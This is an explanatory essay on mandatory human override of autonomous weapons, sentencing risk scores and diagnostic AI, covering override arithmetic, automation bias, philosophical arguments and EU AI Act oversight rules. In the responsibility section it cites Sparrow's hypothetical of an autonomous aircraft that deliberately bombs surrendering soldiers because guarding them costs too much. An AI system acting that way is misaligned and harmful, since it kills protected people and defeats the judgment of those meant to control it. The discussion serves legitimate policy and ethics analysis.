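# Mandatory human override of autonomous weapons, sentencing tools and clinical AI: the arguments and the evidence

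## What a human override is and how to tell whether it works

A human override is a person's decision to reject or change what a machine recommends or is about to do. A mandatory human override is a rule requiring that a person be able to override an automated system, or that a person make or approve the final decision. Many laws and policies contain such rules, including those on weapons, criminal courts and medical care, where a wrong decision can deprive someone of life or liberty. The usual reason for them is that machines make mistakes and a person will catch them. Whether people do catch them, and how many good outputs they spoil in the process, are empirical questions that involve some fairly simple arithmetic.

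Suppose an air-defence battery's computer classifies a fast-moving object on radar as a hostile missile. In one mode, the battery fires only if an officer presses a button, while in another it fires within seconds unless the officer stops it. A judge sentencing a man for burglary has a risk score in the file, which is a statistical estimate of how likely he is to reoffend. The judge may give the score great weight or none, but has to pronounce a sentence either way. In a hospital, software marks a spot on a chest scan as a probable tumour, and a radiologist decides whether the patient needs a biopsy.

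### Where the person stands

The battery's two modes have standard names. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, it acts unless a person stops it. If the officer cannot decide, the first mode holds back the interceptor and lets a real missile through, while the second launches the interceptor whatever the object is.

The risk score and the tumour marker fit neither description. They are *advisory tools*, which give a prediction or suggestion to someone who would have had to decide anyway. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines a human in the loop more loosely, as any decision-maker who keeps the discretion to override a recommendation, which would include the judge and the radiologist. That definition is fine for studying advice, but for weapons it obscures the most important question,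 which is what the machine does when nobody intervenes.

Rules also differ in whether they give a person the power to override a system or a duty to make the decision. An operator who has only the power breaks no rule by never using it. Under a duty to decide, nothing takes effect until a particular person has made the decision. Canada's federal government, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when its agencies use high-risk AI systems, as Green (2022) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. The duty is stricter on paper, but a person can meet it by approving every output without examining it. This *rubber-stamping* is hard to detect from outside, because an officer who checks forty correct classifications and approves them all leaves the same log as one who approves all forty without looking.

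### How a review can go wrong

When a decision is yes-or-no and the right answer can be established later, human review has four possible outcomes. If the machine was wrong, the reviewer may correct the error (a *corrective override*) or let it stand (a *missed override*). If the machine was right, the reviewer may accept its output or replace it with a wrong decision (a *harmful override*). People discussing human oversight tend to overlook harmful overrides.

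A well-known psychological reason people fail to override a machine when they should is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow its output even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. In the classic account, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated task less closely. They found that automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission by accepting the software's mark on a harmless scar, and an error of omission by overlooking a tumour because the software didn't mark it.

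Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and automation bias mainly in terms of attention. Operators become complacent when they have several things to do at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not prevent it. They also conclude that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals. These findings are a problem for any rule that relies mainly on reviewers being trained and staying alert. The review predates today's AI systems, so it cannot provide error rates for them, but it describes a limit on human attention that newer software has no obvious way to remove.

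The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment, which produces harmful overrides. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found a similar pattern in ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. People whose first choice contradicted the AI usually kept that choice, even when the AI was correct. They also kept it in 80% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong, but this doesn't by itself show vigilance, because they usually kept their choice anyway.

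Disregarding a tool is not always aversion, since it makes sense to ignore a tool that performs worse than the person using it. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed the research on AI in judicial decisions and concluded that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That finding alone doesn't show whether judges were right to disregard the tools.

### The arithmetic of overrides

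A reviewer's effect on accuracy depends on how many errors she fixes and how many she makes. Schoeffer and colleagues give the equations for this. Final accuracy is the share of all cases in which the reviewer kept a right output or corrected a wrong one. The tool's own accuracy is the share of all cases in which she kept a right output or replaced it with a wrong one. The difference between the two is the share of corrective overrides minus the share of harmful ones.

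It helps to break this down further. Let the tool err in a share *e* of cases. Let the reviewer correct a share *c* of its errors and spoil a share *h* of its right outputs. Then:

change in accuracy = *e·c* − (1 − *e*)·*h*

If a tool errs in 10% of 1,000 cases, it gets 900 right and 100 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors fixes 60 cases. If she also changes 10% of the right outputs to wrong ones, she adds 90 errors, and accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. If she does this to only 2% of them, she adds 18 errors, and accuracy rises to 94.2%. At that correction rate, she improves accuracy only if she spoils fewer than about 6.7% of the right outputs.

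| Tool's error rate (*e*) | Errors corrected (*c*) | Right outputs spoiled (*h*) | Cases fixed per 1,000 | Cases spoiled per 1,000 | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 60 | 90 | 90% → 87% |
| 10% | 60% | 6.7% | 60 | 60 | 90% → 90% |
| 10% | 60% | 2% | 60 | 18 | 90% → 94.2% |
| 2% | 60% | 2% | 12 | about 20 | 98% → 97.2% |
| 2% | 60% | 1.2% | 12 | 12 | 98% → 98% |

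In the fourth row, the reviewer is as good as in the third, where she improved accuracy considerably, but the tool errs in only 2% of cases. She now makes accuracy worse, because there are so few errors to correct and so many right outputs she might wrongly override. Her break-even point drops from 6.7% to about 1.2%. A reviewer improves accuracy only if *c* is more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times as large as *h*. For a tool with a 10% error rate, she must be over nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. At 2%, she must be over 49 times as likely. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied too heavily on highly accurate automation, so *c* may well fall as the tool improves.

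If a reviewer cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones at all, *c* equals *h*, and any overriding lowers expected accuracy as long as the tool is right more than half the time. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, the tool is 70% accurate and the reviewer overrides 30% of its outputs at random, which lowers accuracy to 58%.

The sum assumes two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong one yields the right one, but many real decisions have more. In an experiment described in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants worked on items where the model had low confidence. In one condition, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion reached the correct answer only 28.9% of the time. A doctor who rightly rejects the software's diagnosis may also replace it with another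 wrong one. For such cases, *c* should count only the overrides that end in a right decision.

### Why the override rate proves so little

The easiest figure for an institution to report is how often its staff override the machine. This rate is not a safe guide to whether they exercise independent judgment, although people read a low rate as rubber-stamping and a high one as independence. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten decisions, seven of which the tool gets right. A reviewer who overrides three of the ten may finish with an accuracy of 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, depending on which three she picks.

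An experiment on used-car prices illustrates the same point with real people. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 participants whether the asking prices in car listings were reasonable, and gave them AI advice designed to be right in exactly 75% of cases. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, which suggests independence, but their overrides made the results worse. Harmful overrides occurred in 20.8% of trials and corrective ones in only 9.7%, so the final accuracy was about 64%, some 11 points below that of the advice alone. In the formula, *c* was about 39% and *h* about 28%. Participants could tell good advice from bad to some degree, but not nearly well enough for their overrides to improve accuracy. They were lay people judging car prices, so we can't infer the rates for radiologists or judges from theirs.

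A rise in accuracy can also wrongly suggest that people have become better at spotting the AI's errors. When Mishra and colleagues showed participants the separate assessments behind the advice, with explanations, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but the share of AI errors that participants caught fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. That fall could be noise, since the researchers found no significant difference across their four conditions on the trials where the AI was wrong. Participants did clearly follow correct advice more often.

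The override rate supports one inference if the tool's error rate is known: a reviewer who overrides more than twice as many cases as the tool gets wrong must be reducing accuracy. Corrective overrides cannot outnumber the tool's errors, so most of her overrides must be harmful. If the tool has a 10% error rate, the threshold is 20% of all cases. Below that threshold, her overrides could be improving accuracy or reducing it.

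A person who disagrees with a machine is not always responding to it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge setting bail saw a risk tool's recommendation in only some cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 24.5% of cases when it was shown and 30.1% when it was not. Most of the apparent overrides would therefore have occurred without the tool. Agreement is just as ambiguous. When a radiologist and the software both report that a scan is clear, her signature does not show whether she looked at it. The scheme for measuring reliance in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does not cover such agreement, because all four of its categories are for cases where the person's initial decision and the AI's advice conflict.

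Even a careful count will be missing some outcomes, because the decision being studied determines which ones can be observed. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have turned up for court had he been released. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem.

### Costs, and aims other than accuracy

Accuracy counts every error equally, which few people would do in any of the three domains. Suppose that each error the reviewer fixes would have caused five times as much harm as each error she introduces. In the first row of the table, she fixed 60 errors and introduced 90. If each introduced error causes one unit of harm, she prevented 300 units and caused 90, so her review prevented far more harm than it caused even though it lowered accuracy. Her break-even *h* rises from 6.7% to about 33%.

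The weights depend on the direction of the override, so one has to do the sum separately for each direction. A radiologist who changes "clear" to "suspicious" may find a tumour, but if she is wrong the patient has an unnecessary biopsy. Changing "suspicious" to "clear" may spare a patient the biopsy, but a mistake sends someone home with cancer. Some arrangements permit only one direction. An officer on the loop who can stop a launch but not order one can correct a false alarm, but not the computer's failure to recognise a real missile. The weights are also open to dispute. A judge setting bail, as Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the task, has to balance public safety and the efficient running of the court against the costs of incarceration, and no formula settles how much each should count.

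An override rule may also have purposes other than accuracy. The 41 policies on government algorithms that Green surveyed are meant to control quality, but also to protect human rights and dignity and to leave room for judgment about individual cases. If a defendant has a moral claim to have a human being decide his sentence, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87% doesn't refute that claim, though one would still want to know how much accuracy is lost by honouring it. Green found that policymakers who invoke rights and dignity seldom cite evidence that human oversight advances them. He also argues that the rules can undermine accountability, because they let vendors and agencies shift the blame for a faulty algorithm onto the low-level employee who was supposed to be watching it.

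## Why weapons, punishment and medical care are singled out

People demand human approval for decisions about weapons, criminal sentences and medical treatment, but not for every email a spam filter discards. If the filter makes a mistake, the recipient can usually find the message in another folder. Some reasons for requiring human approval concern accuracy, so they depend on people actually catching the machine's errors. Others concern what people owe to someone they are about to kill, imprison or operate on, and these might justify a human decision even if it were slightly worse than the machine's.

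The debate is most developed for *autonomous weapon systems*, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Many of the arguments below come from that debate, and not all of them apply to courts and hospitals.

### The case nobody foresaw

The most familiar argument runs as follows:

1. Some decisions do harm that no later decision can undo.
2. A machine acts on patterns that its makers fixed in advance or that it learned from past cases, and sooner or later it will meet a case that doesn't fit them.
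3. A person can recognise such a case and depart from the pattern.
4. So where the harm is irreversible, a person should be able to override the machine.

War offers many examples of the second premise. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. An autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches its *target profile*, such as a certain shape, speed and radar signature. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the user does not choose which person or object will trigger a strike, and probably won't know exactly when or where it will happen. The user therefore has to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. That may be feasible for incoming missiles,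 which remain lawful targets however the battle develops. But a soldier who was fighting when the commander switched the weapon on may have dropped his rifle by the time it detects him. Heyns (2013), then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, gives a harder example in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. A weapon would have to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes.

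The ICRC reports that, apart from mines, armies generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and almost always with an operator who can intervene.

The argument also applies to courts and hospitals. A risk score based only on a man's age and criminal record won't reflect the accident that paralysed him last month, and diagnostic software may not have been trained on any cases of a patient's rare disease. But a court can release a man it wrongly jailed, even if it can't give him back the years, so the first premise is weaker for sentencing than for a missile strike.

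The roboticist Ronald Arkin has replied that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Heyns describes the proposal as an "ethical governor" built into a military robot to keep its use of force within the law. Supporters compare such robots with real soldiers, who do not always behave well. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a civilian may shoot to save himself, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only if the stranger fires first. According to *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015), Arkin holds that armies may use such robots as long as fewer people die than when humans fight.

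The factual claim behind this reply remains unproven. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) called it contentious because evidence was lacking. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* reports that in 2026 Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, was still worried that current technology could not distinguish a wounded or surrendering soldier from one who is still fighting.

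Better evidence for Arkin's claim about average conduct would not settle the matter either, because the argument for an override rests on exceptions. A robot could commit fewer violations than human soldiers over a whole campaign and still fire on a surrendering unit that almost any soldier would have spared. An override would then be valuable if the operator recognized that case and left the robot's correct decisions alone. As the arithmetic of overrides showed, the rarer the machine's errors, the harder it is for the operator to fix more errors than he adds. His overrides may then be worth having only if the errors he fixes are more harmful than the ones he adds.

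Irreversibility doesn't tell us which errors are more harmful, since requiring human approval may cause irreversible harm, as may leaving it out. The US Navy's Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that has defended ships since 1980. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that a person normally controls it but switches it to an automatic mode when more threats approach than a person can handle. If the operator had to approve each shot, some missiles might get through and kill the crew. In a hospital, a tool that accurately spots strokes on brain scans does less good if its alerts wait an hour for a radiologist. A mandate that slows down an accurate tool can cause deaths, and anyone assessing the mandate has to weigh them against the lives that overrides save.

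### A decision by someone who grasps what it means

The argument from dignity does not depend on how often machines err:

1. Killing or punishing a person is so grave that whoever decides to do it should grasp what it means.
2. A machine cannot grasp what it means.
3. So a person should make the decision.

Heyns writes that machines "lack morality and mortality". He thinks a human must decide to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each life lost. He argues that if it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can make it acceptable. He also cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the laws of war implicitly require a human decision to kill, and that any death without one is arbitrary. On this view, enemy soldiers have as much claim to a human decision as civilians do, even though the law permits attacks on them.

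Heyns also worries about the loss of mercy. Soldiers are capable of depravity, but some show more compassion than the law demands. A machine calibrated to meet the legal minimum would show neither depravity nor that extra compassion.

The argument applies to punishment almost as well as to killing. Heyns notes that people let machines make line calls in sport but not decide court cases, and that legal systems avoid trying defendants in their absence. The argument applies poorly to most of medicine, because software that marks a tumour isn't condemning anyone and gives the patient little reason to feel demeaned.

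The philosopher Robert Sparrow supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but he argues in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the strongest version of the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If a commander kills by means of the robot, then someone who understands death did make the decision, and whether the killing is disrespectful becomes largely a matter of convention. Sparrow thinks this is still enough to justify a prohibition. That is not absurd, since customs about handling the dead are also conventional and people take violations of them very seriously.

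It is also unclear how close to the killing the human decision has to be. The ICRC contrasts ordering an immediate attack on a particular armoured vehicle at a particular street corner with activating a weapon that will attack any vehicle matching a signature, somewhere in a given area, within minutes or hours. Arguably, the commander in the second case does not apply his intent to each attack. But a gunner who shells a hillside doesn't know exactly whom he will kill either. Horowitz, whose office at the Pentagon rewrote the American policy on these weapons, objects that the phrase "meaningful human control" implies closer supervision than many existing weapons allow. A defender of the dignity argument therefore has to either condemn much of ordinary warfare or explain why it matters so much that a machine makes the final selection.

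Wherever the line is drawn, a signature alone cannot meet the argument's requirement, because an officer who approves a list of targets without reviewing it has given no thought to any of the people he is about to kill.

### Someone to answer for it

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for someone else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Had a pilot done this, he would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow argues that here there is nobody to charge:

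1. Armies may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, because they may have disclosed the risk, and because a machine that learns from experience makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot, because the machine chose the target.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish a thing that doesn't suffer.
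5. So armies may not use such weapons.

He bases the first premise partly on respect for the dead, whose relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The premise also has a practical basis, since a war crime cannot be prosecuted if nobody is responsible for it.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, raised the same problem for learning machines in general, which would include sentencing software and diagnostic tools that learn. He argued that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. In courts and medicine, however, a judge pronounces the sentence and a doctor orders the treatment, so the gap is widest if the machine's output takes effect without them.

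Simpson and Müller deny that deploying a nearly autonomous machine releases anyone from responsibility. They compare the machine to a child soldier, who can choose his targets but is not fully responsible for what he does. The adults who armed him and led him into battle are responsible for his killings. In the same way, they argue, the senior officers and politicians who send out robots are responsible for what the robots do.

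Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may be nobody's fault. An engineer builds a bridge to withstand certain loads and conditions, and if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, there may be no one to blame. Some patients who take a malaria drug hallucinate, and a regulator can judge whether this happens too often only by looking at everyone who takes it. The two argue that the crucial question about a weapon is likewise whether it distributes risk fairly, and they want governments to regulate its design and manufacture accordingly.

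Horowitz similarly argues that, in military practice, a commander who authorises a mission answers for the force used in it, even if nobody approves each shot. The ICRC, which is much more critical of autonomous weapons, also holds that commanders remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful, whatever technical tasks they leave to machines.

Showing that a court could convict the commander is harder. Heyns points out that commanders normally answer for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known that he was planning it, and a commander may not understand the software well enough to meet that test. The remedies Heyns lists include assigning responsibility before deployment and recording every lethal use so that investigators can review it. Neither requires anyone to approve each attack. If such measures work, the responsibility argument supports a rule about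 who answers for the system, and a mandatory override is only one way to establish who does.

### The moral crumple zone

A legislature might still require a human decision so that someone is always answerable for the result. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how this can go wrong. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas in a *moral crumple zone* the nearest human operator protects the automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, although he had little control over it.

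One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and this override made the accident much worse. Early press coverage blamed human error, and a presidential commission also emphasised it. But the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters, one of which clogged and started the accident, and the designers had built a control room where operators could not see vital information.

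A missed override can have the same result. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who was at the wheel to take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges when Elish was writing.

Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone shows that adding a person to the process doesn't always create someone who is truly responsible, and may only create someone to blame. She objects that the blame falls on the wrong person, so she relies on something like Sparrow's premise that someone ought to be answerable rather than refuting it. A mandate can avoid her objection if the reviewer can see what the machine relied on, has time to examine it and is free to reject the machine's output.

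Better design could give many reviewers these things. A judge, for example, can adjourn a hearing to read a file. But some systems leave too little time for any reviewer. Heyns warns that a supervisor's power to override may be of little use when the machine decides in nanoseconds and she has no access to its information. Sparrow describes a related problem for fighter pilots who rely on a computer to tell friend from foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but it depends on an identification the computer has already made. For such systems, it makes more sense to hold the people who chose to deploy them responsible. Elish's handful of well-known accidents cannot establish how often operators are unfairly blamed.

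### A hearing before a judge

A defendant may object to a risk score for a different reason. He is entitled to have the court consider his own conduct and circumstances before it punishes him, and to put his case to someone he might persuade. A score reflects how people who resemble him on certain measures have behaved, and his plea cannot change it. A judge must therefore pass the sentence and be free to disregard the score. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, made a similar due process claim. The argument has some force for a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment, but none for weapons, because enemy soldiers don't get a hearing before an attack.

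One reply is that two judges can give the same burglar different sentences, just as two doctors can read the same scan differently. A hearing before a person is worth less to the defendant if his sentence depends mainly on which judge he gets. A fixed formula at least gives the same score for the same inputs. Judges also generalise from past defendants, and do so less openly than a formula does.

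These are good reasons to show judges a score, and perhaps to make them explain why they depart from it, but not to let the score determine the sentence. A tool can be consistently wrong, and two defendants with the same score may differ in ways that ought to matter, as the paralysed man differs from other burglars of his age and record. But the hearing argument requires a judge who might change his mind. If he adopts the score whatever the defendant says, the hearing cannot affect the sentence.

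### What a doctor owes a patient

In medicine, the argument starts from a doctor's professional duty to use her judgment in the interests of the particular patient, a duty software does not have. The patient also normally has to agree to treatment, and his consent means little unless someone has explained the options and risks and answered his questions. So a doctor should decide what to recommend rather than simply pass on what a machine proposes.

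The doctor's duty to do what is best for the patient is a weak basis for overriding an accurate tool, though, because she may fail him by overruling software that diagnoses his condition better than she does. The need for consent is a firmer basis for a narrower requirement, that someone explain the treatment and arguably also say that software proposed it and how often the software is wrong. It doesn't follow that this person must be able to reject the proposal.

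Medicine differs greatly from weapons and sentencing because a conscious and competent patient can give up his claim to human judgment, while armies and courts do not ask permission from the people they kill or imprison. A well-informed patient might even prefer the machine's decision to the doctor's.

### Which arguments need overrides to improve decisions

Many states and campaigners favour a standard of *meaningful human control* for autonomous weapons, under which people must understand and be able to direct and limit a weapon's use of force. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) try to make this standard more precise by working out what the ethical and legal arguments against autonomous weapons require. The same method can be applied to courts and hospitals, and it shows that the arguments require different things.

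| Argument | Where it fits best | Must overrides improve decisions? | What the human has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen cases | All three domains, weapons above all | Yes | Spot the exceptions and leave right outputs alone |
| Dignity | Killing and punishment | No | Think about the person before deciding |
| Responsibility | All three domains | No | Have enough control to answer for the result |
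| Individual hearing | Courts | No | Listen, and be open to persuasion |
| Professional duty | Medicine | Yes | Overrule the tool only where the doctor's judgment is better |
| Informed consent | Medicine | No | Explain the treatment and the tool's part in it |

The first argument could justify giving a person only the power to stop the machine. The arguments from dignity and the right to a hearing require a person to make the decision, because an officer who lets a strike go ahead by doing nothing may not have thought about it. Evidence that reviewers approve whatever the machine proposes would therefore weaken most of these arguments, including several that don't depend on accuracy.

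Evidence that overrides make decisions less accurate would not refute the dignity argument. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* gives this as a reason for campaigners to rely on it. It argues that better technology could answer the objection that these weapons endanger civilians, and that this objection also implies that using them against combatants is acceptable if no civilians are harmed. But anyone who insists on a human decision even where machines would kill fewer people by mistake has to accept the extra deaths. Heyns accepts this in principle. He holds that if it is wrong for machines to decide whom to kill, no other consideration can justify it, though the civilians whom a more accurate weapon would spare might well disagree.

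## The European Union's oversight duty and similar mandates

In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, which the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* calls the world's first horizontal AI law, meaning one that covers many industries. Its heaviest duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include sentencing scores and much diagnostic software. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems and lists what the human must be able to do. The *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, such as a court or hospital that uses it, share the work of making this oversight possible.

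### What the provider has to build

Providers must design a high-risk AI system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly any that remain after the provider has met the AI Act's other requirements. Human oversight is therefore supposed to add to the protection a well-made system gives rather than compensate for poor design.

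The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it might design a screen that shows a radiologist which part of a scan set off a warning, or instruct the hospital to have a second doctor read certain scans. Whatever the provider chooses, the overseer must be able to do five things, so far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

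1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect malfunctions and unexpected behaviour.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the system's output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt, with a stop button or something similar.

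The fourth ability lets a person override the system but does not oblige them to make each decision. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve a system's actions beforehand, so a provider could in principle comply by putting a human "on the loop", where they monitor the system and can intervene.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on camera with a database. No deployer may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities, which are presumably among the main users of such software.

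The second ability looks the least useful, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. The provision might do more good if it leads providers to change the design, for example by having the radiologist record her own reading before seeing the system's output, but the text doesn't require that.

### What the deployer has to supply

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk who needs his manager's permission to depart from a score presumably lacks the authority. What counts as support is less clear. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time for each case or a maximum caseload, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. If a hospital gives a radiologist far more scans than she can examine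 properly, a regulator could argue that she lacks the necessary support, but could not cite a numerical limit from either article.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. They must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, though these may not show whether the people overseeing it approved its outputs without properly reviewing them.

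### How courts and hospitals come under the Act

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so attempts to require human control of weapons have taken place elsewhere. It covers courts through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses including law enforcement and the administration of justice. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* gives the example of a tool that estimates for a criminal court how likely someone is to reoffend. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* covers tools that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts. *Recital 61*, in the Act's preamble, justifies this by the risk of bias, errors and opacity, and by the possible effect on the right to a fair trial.

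Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* explains that Article 6(3) exempts a listed tool if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. In the Commission's examples, software that drafts a judgment is high-risk, but software that sorts incoming claims by type is exempt. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and identifies factual questions she hasn't addressed is also exempt, provided it doesn't suggest how to answer them. The judge has already reached her own view by then, which reduces the danger that she will simply defer to the tool.

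Reoffending scores do not qualify for the exemption, because they involve *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A court therefore can't avoid the oversight duty by saying that its judges give the score little weight. That seems right, since nobody can easily check how much weight a judge gave it.

These examples are the Commission's interpretation, and some of those affected disagree with its approach. The Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. In July, sixteen arbitration institutions warned that the draft might impose duties on the wrong parties and obscure who is accountable for a decision made with AI, according to Mondaq.

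The Act covers medical devices through product-safety law. Article 6(1), which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* reproduces, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third party to assess the product. Tumour-detection software that needs such an assessment must comply with Article 14 as well as medical-device law. Software that doesn't need one is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

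### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. The EU postponed them because the technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that are supposed to supervise and assess the systems. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the deadline for the uses in Annex III, including those in courts, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

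The Act will apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court could therefore keep using an existing risk score until then without meeting Article 14. A diagnostic tool sold only to private hospitals before August 2028 might never have to meet it.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit particular requirements of the Act for products already covered by safety laws that protect people equally well. In principle, those requirements could include human oversight of medical devices. The Omnibus relaxed a separate rule on staff knowledge, so deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Article 26 still requires training for the people assigned to oversight.

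### Rules against purely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike the AI Act, which covers what the overseer is able to do, Article 22 applies based on whether a human took part at all. A separate EU directive similarly restricts automated decisions by criminal law enforcement agencies.

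Green objects that any nominal human involvement is enough to escape such laws, at least by their letter. A lender could refuse loans by algorithm and pay someone to click "confirm". European regulators have tried to close this loophole. The group of data protection authorities that advised on the GDPR wrote that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has said that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22.

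Green notes that both bodies suggest detecting rubber-stamping by checking how often the reviewer disagrees with the algorithm, and treating the decisions as solely automated if she agrees too often. The override rate is a poor guide to independent judgment, as the arithmetic of overrides showed, and using it as a legal test could make decisions worse. If a tool is rarely wrong, a reviewer who has to disagree with it more often to satisfy the regulator will mostly override correct outputs.

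Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that "solely" was the most common wording. He collected laws, bills, official guidance, and documents about two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, used in criminal justice and child welfare respectively. He sorted the policies by their main requirement.

| What the policy demands | Number | Example | Green's main objection |
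|---|---|---|---|
| No decision "solely" by machine, or safeguards for such decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | Nominal human involvement may be enough |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a human make the final decision in high-impact cases | People tend to override in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines "meaningful" |

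Twelve of the policies in the first group let a person ask for a human to reconsider a machine's decision. Green points out that the person must ask after the decision has already harmed them, and may not know about the right or have the means to use it. The second group includes material from the tools' makers. Northpointe, which developed the sentencing tool COMPAS, wrote that staff should be encouraged to use their professional judgment and override the score where appropriate.

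### Green's two charges

The third group of policies doesn't define meaningful oversight, but Green identified three components in them. The reviewer must be free to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must consider all relevant information rather than depend on the output. These components closely match the abilities in Article 14, so his objections apply to it as well.

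He first argues that the policies assume an ability that people mostly lack. Judges can already reject risk scores, but he cites evidence that they tend to do so in the wrong cases. In some experiments, explanations meant to help reviewers understand the algorithm made people trust its recommendations more even when these were wrong. Reviewers are also expected to consider everything relevant, but judges, law students and lay people in simulated cases gave more weight to a defendant's risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk score. Outside experiments, too, police officers in London who reviewed matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were.

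Green also makes an argument that doesn't depend on any particular experiment. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. He thinks evaluating a prediction is harder than making one. If he is right, agencies are giving their staff a harder job than the one they already did worse than the algorithm.

This argument is weaker than it seems. A judge who predicts reoffending less accurately than the score does on average may still recognise an exception like the paralysed burglar. But she also has to leave correct scores alone, and Green's evidence suggests that people are bad at telling correct scores from incorrect ones.

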